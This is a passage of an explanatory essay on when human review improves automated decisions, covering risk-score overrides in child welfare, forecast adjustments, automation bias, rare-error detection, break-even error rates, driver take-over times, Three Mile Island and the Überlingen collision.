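The best evidence for human involvement comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from government records on the family. The fault made some database queries return zero when the family did have a relevant history, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, including some from before the tool was introduced.

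The workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they were right. In this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

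Workers were less good at noticing when a score was too high, and their decisions differed clearly only among the highest scores. Families with the very highest scores for risk of removal from home were labeled "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all families with this label and 43% of those who had it only because of the fault.

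These errors gave the model zeros where its training data had contained real histories. This situation was new for the model, but the workers were still handling ordinary reports about ordinary families. They could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records on another system. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well without that practice.

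The study gives better evidence about correct overrides than about wrong ones. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so when a worker overrode one, nobody could say whether the worker or the score was right. The data show that people caught many of the errors, but not whether they did better overall than the software would have done alone.

### When the machine gets worse and people do too

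Liu and colleagues tested the argument more directly. They recruited 1,296 online participants for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying someone's profession from a short biography. For the court tasks, the AI had learned only from defendants in their mid-twenties or older. For the biographies, it had learned only from texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases of the kind the AI had learned from and ten of the kind it had not. A sixth of the participants worked without any AI help, which gives these results for each side alone:

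| Task | AI, familiar cases | Person, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | Person, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The AI lost between 7 and 14 points on unfamiliar cases. But people also lost about 5 points on both court tasks, although young defendants were presumably no newer to them than older ones. The unfamiliar cases must also have been harder, so novelty can't explain all of the AI's losses. Guessing would have scored 50% on these tasks, and neither people nor the AI did much better than that on young defendants. Handing those cases to people would have raised the score by about one point on one task and lowered it by nearly two on the other.

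On biographies, people did better with the unfamiliar texts than with the familiar ones, and the AI did worse. But the AI was still 8 points ahead on the unfamiliar texts, so it would have been a mistake to let people decide.

Participants who had the AI's help did not significantly outperform the AI alone on unfamiliar cases in any version of the experiment, and on biographies they always did significantly worse. For release terms, they overrode the AI's wrong predictions more often when the defendant was young, as we would expect if people help more in new situations. But in most versions they also overrode its correct predictions more often.

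The participants were not judges, the programs were simple linear models, and Liu and colleagues deliberately chose data splits that lowered the AI's performance. The results are now more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting how well people would perform with a current system. They still show that a narrowing performance gap between person and machine is weak evidence for involving the person.

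### Large and small corrections

Business forecasting has a much larger record of people claiming to see exceptions. Many companies use software to predict next month's sales from past sales, and planners then raise or lower the figure. A planned promotion is a good candidate for a broken-leg exception, because the software has no information about it and the planners have usually run promotions before.

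Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did harm. In an earlier article on the same companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners who make large changes are likely to have reliable news of a specific event, because they will have to answer for the change if it goes wrong. Small changes, in their view, are more often made by people who feel they ought to do something.

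The planners also saw exceptions far more often than they can have occurred. According to a working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The paper also reviews laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept making changes even though a display showed that this was costing them money.

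Optimism made the planners' changes less helpful, because more than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes raised forecasts that were already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, and would have reduced it by more than 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward changes. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not how much they were likely to sell, so the comparison was unfair to them.

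A larger analysis weakens the case for planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically helped for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Like most of the bail judges with private information, the planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

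An organisation can at least see the size of a proposed correction before the outcome is known, and it can learn the reason by asking. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners never to change a forecast without recording an explicit reason. With those records, a company could separate "we are halving the price in June" from "this looks low", and later find out which kind of reason was worth acting on.

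### What newer models change

It is harder to tell what is new to a large language model, because its training data may cover almost any topic and users can't inspect that data. Users also often don't know how accurate the model is on their task. Byun and Wilder, cited earlier for finding that people and models make similar forecasting errors, also calculated the loss from this uncertainty.

In their model, a person and an AI each estimate some unknown quantity. The person doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth, only that their covariance with it is at least δ. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let γ be the largest covariance that the person's errors and the AI's errors might have, and let s be the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is due to error. The person can be sure of gaining from the AI's estimate only if

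γ < δ·s

If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, γ is zero or negative, and any positive δ is enough. If they tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be good or the person has to be poor. A person who knew exactly how the AI performed could gain from any new information in its estimate. But on a new kind of question, nobody has a record of the AI's performance, so the person can't safely assume a high δ. Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist who can easily ask a model to predict the results of many experiments, but would have to run the experiments to find out how good the predictions are.

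This result is about whether the AI helps the person, but the same difficulty applies to whether the person helps the AI, because someone who doesn't know how reliable a machine is on a new kind of case also doesn't know when to overrule it.

There is some evidence that newer image models make mistakes more like people's. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the mistakes of people and models on distorted images, and grades each distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. Of the three types of model it covers, those that process both images and text were the most consistently similar to people across mild and severe distortions. When a model's mistakes are similar to people's, a human checker can catch fewer of them. The paper compares people and models working separately, so it doesn't show how well a person would correct a model.

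### When to trust an expert's instinct

In many unfamiliar situations, people hope that someone experienced will sense that something is wrong. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments were flawed, while Gary Klein had studied experts who made good ones. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person has had the opportunity to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

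Poker meets the first condition, regularity, even though any hand can lose, because good play reliably improves a player's chances. Confidence doesn't make up for the lack of either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

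Both conditions held for the fire commanders Klein studied. They usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would go, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. This worked because they had more than a decade of experience with fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could similarly recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Some of the signs they used were the opposite of the signs in adults, so an excellent nurse from an adult ward might have confidently misjudged these babies.

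A wholly new situation meets neither condition, because nobody has practised it or had feedback on it, and nobody knows whether the familiar signs still mean what they used to. Most emergencies are only partly new, though, and a commander at an unusual fire still knows a great deal about fire. People can also reason from first principles where instinct doesn't help, as with the broken leg, but that takes time and depends on understanding the situation correctly.

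### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later, as designed. A few minutes after that, the operators sharply reduced their flow.

They did so because of the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. A high level normally meant that the system had plenty of water, and the operators' training had stressed that they must not let the tank fill completely. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators also thought the valve was shut, because an indicator light showed that it had received the signal to close.

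About half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators did what the argument for people recommends, reasoning from general knowledge of the plant when they faced a situation they did not recognise. Like the adult-ward nurse, they relied on a sign whose meaning had reversed. The safety system they overrode followed a much cruder rule, which was to add water when the pressure fell too low. That rule happened to cover the accident, even though the accident was new to the operators. The 737 MAX pilots later faced automatic behaviour that was unfamiliar in a different way.

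The situation need not have been new to the operators at Three Mile Island, but nobody had passed on to them the lesson of a similar incident in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve of the same kind had stuck open there, and the Davis-Besse operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and avoided serious damage.

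People also stopped the leak, more than two hours into the accident, when a recently arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve and the crew closed a backup valve behind it. Automation had not fixed the stuck valve, so a plant with nobody in the control room would have needed some other way to isolate it. One accident can't show how often operators do more harm than good in an emergency, but it does show that people aren't always a safe default when something strange happens.

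### Who is the case new to?

When a situation is new to the machine, that is a useful but rough warning that the machine may fail. In the court data, the program's accuracy fell by about one point on one unfamiliar group and by 13 on another, and nobody could have predicted the difference just from knowing that both groups were unfamiliar. An organisation can better estimate the drop by testing a system on groups or periods that it deliberately left out of the training data.

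Predicting whether a person will do better requires evidence about the person. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had handled many similar families, could see the correct records, and had practised without the score. An organisation can check for all three before it writes a rule that refers unfamiliar cases to its staff. It can also make fewer cases unfamiliar to staff by circulating reports of near misses or rehearsing failures in a simulator.

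These studies give no general reason to expect a person to judge a case better than the machine when the case is new to everyone, as in 1983, when a warning system mistook sunlight for missiles. A person may still be able to recognise that neither their own judgement nor the machine's is reliable, and choose the action that would do the least harm if they are wrong.

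## How often must a machine fail before human checking pays?

For familiar cases, a machine's past error rate is the obvious guide to whether someone should check its outputs. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs, checking does more good than harm once more than about one output in 13 is wrong, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a wrong override, the threshold falls to about one in 240. But reviewers' performance varies with the error rate, and it is often worst with machines that seldom fail.

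### Two error rates

"Error rate" can mean the share of all outputs that are wrong (the base rate of automation error) or the share of alarms that are false. The two can be very different when a machine detects something rare.

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America are likely to have cancer. Suppose a program reads the scans of 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer. It detects 95% of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy women.

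| Output | Cancer | No cancer | Share of these outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 | 199 | 84% |
| All-clear | 2 | 9,761 | 0.02% |
| All outputs | 40 | 9,960 | 2% |

The program classifies 98% of the women correctly, but 84% of its alarms are false. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 249 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are cancers. If only 4 of the 10,000 women had cancer, about 98% of the alarms would be false. The same arithmetic applies to missile warnings.

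To decide what a person should check, an organisation needs to know the share of wrong outputs in the batch that person will see. Here that share is 2% if a doctor checks every scan, 84% if the doctor checks only the alarms, and 0.02% if only the all-clears.

### The break-even point

In the net-benefit formula, p is the machine's error rate, d the share of errors corrected, f the share of correct outputs spoiled, and L and W the losses from a missed error and a wrong override. If we ignore delay and labour, the gains and losses are equal when

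p·d·L = (1 − p)·f·W

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

p* = f·W / (d·L + f·W)

Checking pays when the machine's error rate is above p*. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any particular workplace.

| Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Cost of a missed error relative to a wrong override | Break-even error rate (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Equal | 7.7% |
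| 30% | 5% | Equal | 14.3% |
| 60% | 5% | 20 times | 0.4% |

Halving the reviewer's success at catching errors nearly doubles the break-even rate, but how harmful the mistakes are relative to each other can matter far more. Any harm from delay or expense for labour raises the break-even rate further.

Which errors a check removes and which it adds also depends on which outputs the person checks. Suppose a doctor with d at 60% and f at 5% checks only the alarms in the screening example. The doctor dismisses about 119 false alarms but also about 2 real cancers, so the check is worthwhile unless missing a cancer is more than about 60 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. If the same doctor checks only the all-clears, they find about one missed cancer but needlessly recall 488 healthy women. That check is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 400 times as bad. If the ratio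 is 200, this doctor would do harm by checking either group.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula treats d and f as fixed, but both can change with the error rate. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Each driver did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. Their miss rate was more than twice as high in the 4% session. In a later experiment, the effect grew as hazards became rarer, down to 1% of clips, and telling people about it beforehand didn't prevent it.

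Detection can keep getting worse at much lower frequencies. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone app. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the explanation that people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people shifted heavily towards answering "absent" (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets apart from everything else did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

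A reviewer who is more reluctant to object will miss more errors but spoil fewer correct outputs. In the standard model of detection, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs might, by becoming more reluctant, catch 33% and spoil 1%. If missing an error and spoiling a correct output are equally harmful, the break-even error rate then falls from 7.7% to 2.9%, so the reviewer can improve on a more accurate machine than before. When nearly all outputs are right, it makes sense to require strong evidence before changing one.

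This caution makes outcomes worse when missed errors are very harmful. Suppose 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and each missed error does 100 units of harm while each wrong override does 1. The reviewer prevents about 550 units of harm on balance before the shift, but only about 320 after it.

Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting improves accuracy when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but the average student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to identify it.

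In these experiments, people searched for targets without seeing a machine's answer. A rare machine error is similar to a rare target, but a reviewer who sees the machine's answer may also be inclined to accept it.

### Looking at the evidence and still accepting the answer

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias also includes cases where a person looks at the contrary evidence and still accepts the machine's answer.

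Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, observed both. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had an automated aid that suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned these 42 that the aid could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses. In the main experiment, the aid was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the next one.

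Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis (36% to 50%, depending on the version). Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading that would have shown the diagnosis to be wrong. Students who accepted it spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error, so they may have looked without taking in what they saw. An employer who tracked only whether reviewers opened the right files would have counted those 11 as diligent.

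Still, the students improved on the aid. They rejected its wrong diagnosis in 24 of 42 cases, so d was 57%, and they accepted nearly all of its correct ones. With f so close to zero, checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if it takes little time. But this estimate of d comes from a single fault, and the students would probably have caught it more often if they had never seen the aid's diagnosis.

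### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) says that full automation leaves a person with two jobs, monitoring a system designed not to fail and taking over if it does. People are poor at long periods of monitoring, especially when failures are rare. An operator who used to deal with a fault every week may go two years without one, and then face one that the automation couldn't handle.

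The life-support experiment also gives some evidence of skill loss. The students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute sessions, and those with an aid used it in the three between. From the first session to the last, students whose aid only suggested a diagnosis or a list of actions became considerably better at keeping the capsule's oxygen in range, while students whose aid also carried out the repair became slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant, but Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak, and no group became significantly worse at diagnosing faults.

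Two hours with an aid can't show what happens to someone who relies on one for years. The risk of losing skill is still worth taking seriously because it is worse than becoming cautious. A cautious reviewer catches fewer errors but also spoils fewer correct outputs, while an unskilled one may catch fewer errors and spoil just as many. In the table above, this loss of skill corresponds to the drop in the share of errors caught from 60% to 30%, which raises the break-even rate to 14.3%.

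Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same problem now affects people who supervise AI agents, some of whom stop looking closely at the permission prompts they approve. They recommend that organisations rotate overseers and give them regular practice at the underlying work. This practice takes time, which a fair comparison with the machine alone should include.

### Is 70% reliability enough?

An automated aid must be about 70% reliable to be useful, according to a widely cited estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007). They combined earlier experiments and concluded that people with a less reliable aid tend to do worse than people with none.

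Later work supports the general idea more than the exact number. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a detection task with no aid or with one that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, which is consistent with a threshold anywhere between 60% and 85%. They also note that people in recent studies performed well below the best they could have achieved with their aids.

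The 70% estimate concerns whether a machine helps a person, so we can't use it to find the point at which human checking stops improving a machine's outputs. A machine with 70% accuracy is wrong 30% of the time, far above the 7.7% break-even rate for our illustrative reviewer. That reviewer would improve the machine's outputs considerably, but might do even better by ignoring the machine.

A single reliability figure is also ambiguous for rare events. The screening program is right in 98% of all cases but in only 16% of its alarms, so whether it passes a 70% test depends on which figure is used.

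### Correcting a machine that was right

Human checkers can also trust a good machine too little. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, asked 36 people to detect financial fraud with the help of software. They told some participants that the software was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

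Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) examine this problem in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on their paper and uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

When a machine is rarely wrong, a reviewer can do more harm than good by changing even a few correct outputs. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer fixes 6 of them. If all errors are equally harmful, the review makes the results worse overall once the reviewer spoils more than 6 of the 990 correct outputs. Most reviewers who disagree with the machine even occasionally would probably exceed that number.

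One likely cause is that people feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute, so they are uncomfortable approving the machine's answer every time. In-Mind also suggests that people underestimate how accurate these systems are, even after seeing the statistics. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, describe a related hypothesis that people do a task themselves when their confidence in their own ability exceeds their trust in the machine. In the August 2026 version of their radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues report that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

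People may not treat checking as separate from doing the task themselves. When Faas and colleagues asked participants to oversee an AI that graded tests, most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. This undermined the time savings meant to justify the AI.

In-Mind also suggests that people discount advice when they think it comes from a machine, but an experiment with Greek teachers found the opposite in one situation.

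### Teachers and the harsh grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers to review one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the grade came from a human colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI. Every teacher also saw which of the student's five answers were correct.

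When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave grades that averaged 1.39 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened this gap from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference (1.94 points for a colleague and 1.82 for an AI).

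The teachers trusted the AI more than a colleague only when it was strict. Those who rated the grader as more competent corrected harsh grades less, which may explain much of the effect. But the researchers asked about competence after the teachers had chosen their grades, so some may have given answers that justified their choices.

The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to move far from the proposed grade. That grade was always 3 points off, and the teachers corrected only about half of the error when the grade was too harsh and somewhat less when it was too lenient. Yet they had a list from which they could work out the right grade. In ordinary marking the right grade is harder to see, and time pressure or fatigue could make people more or less willing to change the proposed one.

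Teachers in the experiment saw only wrong grades, so it measures how well they correct errors but not how often they would have changed a correct grade to a wrong one.

People accept wrong answers in some experiments and reject right ones in others. One likely reason is when they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before reaching their own. The teachers and the engineering students started from a proposed answer, while the doctors in the kidney trial gave a diagnosis first and then tended to stick to it. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's output may therefore reduce automation bias but lead to more needless corrections.

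### Planting errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can add some on purpose. Airports in many countries already do something similar. Threat Image Projection software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and reveals that it was a test as soon as the screener spots it.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. For a reviewer with f at 5% and equal costs, the same improvement would lower the break-even error rate only from 6.8% to 6.2%.

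In another experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Planted errors may therefore help reviewers catch the failures an organisation already knows about, but not the unforeseen ones that are often the reason for human oversight.

Earlier results are also mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that improved detection of rare targets in a series of seven experiments was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases were no better than having two people screen each image.

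### Changing the feedback

Caruso and colleagues found that telling reviewers after every case whether they were right was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect. Reviewers who are told hundreds of times that there was nothing to find have good reason to expect nothing in the next case.

Epping and colleagues instead changed the mix of cases on which people received feedback. They recruited 290 people through DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also got feedback on images with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancerous cells.

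When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms for 10% to 15% of the others. When 50% did, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Balanced feedback therefore raises both d and f, so it is useful mainly where a missed error is much worse than a wrong override.

Adjusting the answers afterwards worked better. Some users gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each person's tendency to guess too high or too low, averaged nine people's estimates, and then corrected the average with the same formula:

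log-odds of the new estimate = α · (log-odds of the old estimate) + β

The log-odds of a probability q is the natural logarithm of q / (1 − q). The researchers chose α and β to fit the known answers. If both were 1, for example, an estimate of 35% would become 59%, and a cell that the group had narrowly dismissed would count as cancerous. With the 20% feedback, this method reduced misses to about 9% and false alarms to about 3%, while a simple vote by nine people missed 28%.

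An organisation could do the same with people who check a machine. It would ask them how likely each output is to be wrong, and decide separately how high that likelihood must be before anyone changes the output. It would need enough past cases with known answers to make the correction, and enough reviewers per case to average their estimates. Nine reviewers per case would be too expensive for most decisions.

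### Checking fewer cases

The easiest remedy may be to send people only the cases the machine marks as uncertain. Suppose again that a machine errs in 10 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer in the example checked every case, the total would rise to about 54 errors. But suppose the machine marks 50 cases as uncertain, and these include 7 of its 10 errors. The error rate in that batch is 14%, above the break-even rate of 7.7%. If the reviewer checks only those 50 cases, they fix about 4 errors and introduce about 2, so the total falls from 10 to 8.

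Errors are also more common in the smaller batch, which should make the reviewer less likely to assume every output is fine. Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI help, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions properly.

Referral works only if the machine's uncertainty reliably predicts its mistakes. In this example, three errors remain among the 950 confident outputs, which no reviewer sees, and a machine can be most confident about the unfamiliar cases it handles badly. An organisation can estimate how many such errors there are by having experts examine a random sample of the confident outputs. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even error rate is 0.4%. To be 95% sure that the rate among confident outputs is lower than that, the experts would have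 to examine about 750 of them and find no errors.

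## How much time does a person need to help?

A person can correct a machine's mistake only if they finish before the mistake does harm. We can measure time pressure as a ratio:

time ratio = time available before harm / time the person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act

An accountant who needs two hours to check a batch of payments that will go out in eight hours has a ratio of 4. Someone who needs one second to stop a press that will close on a colleague's hand in half a second has a ratio of 0.5. If the ratio is below 1, the person is too late, however skilled they are, so d (the share of errors corrected) falls to zero in the net-benefit formula. The person can still spoil correct outputs and costs money. If the ratio is above 1, the person has a chance to help but may use the time badly.

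### Taking back the wheel

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then sound an alarm for the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control, nearly all in simulators. Take-over time runs from the alarm, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, though the averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

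Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) sounds an alarm when it is 210 metres, or 7 seconds, from a stopped lorry. Hard braking (7.5 m/s²) stops the car in 60 metres, so the driver has 150 metres, or 5 seconds, to start braking. Take-over time averaged 2.54 seconds when drivers were not holding a phone or other device and 3.61 seconds when they were. The time ratio (time available divided by take-over time) is about 2.0 for the average driver with free hands and 1.4 for the average one holding a device.

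Both ratios look safe for an average driver, but a crash is more likely to involve a slow one. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than average. Response times usually cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. The table below assumes a lognormal distribution, which has this shape, and a standard deviation of 40% of the average. The 40% is an illustrative guess.

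| Driver | Average take-over time | Ratio for the average driver | Drivers who brake too late | Time by which 99% have braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 2.5 s | 2.0 | 3% | 5.8 s |
| Holding a device | 3.6 s | 1.4 | 15% | 8.2 s |

On these assumptions, about one in seven drivers holding a device would hit the lorry, even though the average driver has more than a second to spare. To give 99% of them enough time, the alarm would have to sound about 10 seconds before the collision instead of 7. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews. According to one, 10 seconds is adequate, and according to the other, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

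They also found that average take-over times and their standard deviations were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). Conditions that raise the average therefore tend to widen the spread too, so the slowest drivers' times rise by more than the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers in no particular hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The researchers who ran the experiment argued for reporting the whole distribution instead of a single figure.

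Some slow drivers could have been faster. In one study, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average to take over, presumably because they saw no reason to rush. Drivers in urgent situations averaged 2.25 seconds, so some of the late brakers in the table would probably hurry when they saw the lorry. But Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers with more time generally perform better, even though they take over more slowly. The meta-analysis measured how soon drivers acted, not whether they did the right thing.

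### Reacting and diagnosing

Drivers in one of the fastest experiments braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. They knew what the sign meant and how to respond, so they had little to diagnose or decide. At Three Mile Island, alarms and instruments showed that something was wrong, but more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leaking valve.

Most take-over experiments are much more like the stop sign example. The alarm tells the driver to take over, and the obstacle is usually in plain view. When a machine fails without an alarm, the person also has to notice the failure, and the time this takes is hard to measure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that when drivers on real roads step in on their own initiative, there is often no alarm from which to measure their response time.

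Practice helps people respond faster to a familiar problem. In one experiment, drivers were on average one second faster the second time they took over than the first. But a drill in which staff press a stop button when they hear a buzzer mostly measures how quickly they can act, not how long they would need to work out what had gone wrong. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly to a fault on the 737 MAX raises the same concern about the time needed to diagnose it.

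### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges data with other aircraft so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, records the sequence of events to the second.

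| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
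| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports to the controller that it is descending |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

Both aircraft were still descending when they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev crew had plenty of time to follow TCAS. The Boeing's pilot had switched off the autopilot and begun to descend about two seconds after the instruction, and 36 seconds remained. But the Tupolev crew did not have time to work out which of two conflicting instructions was right. That depended on what the Boeing was doing, which the controller didn't know, and the controller even told the crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

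In this case the machine had the private information, but its instructions would work only if both crews followed them. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Either set of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the machine while the other followed a person.

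Besides the crew's choice, BFU blames the controller's late reaction, the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested, and official rules on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to the passage of the report that FlightGlobal quotes, following a TCAS instruction is the only response the system's design allows for. Under a clear rule to follow TCAS, the pilots would still have flown the aircraft but would not have had to choose between TCAS and the controller.

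### A fighter that pulls itself up

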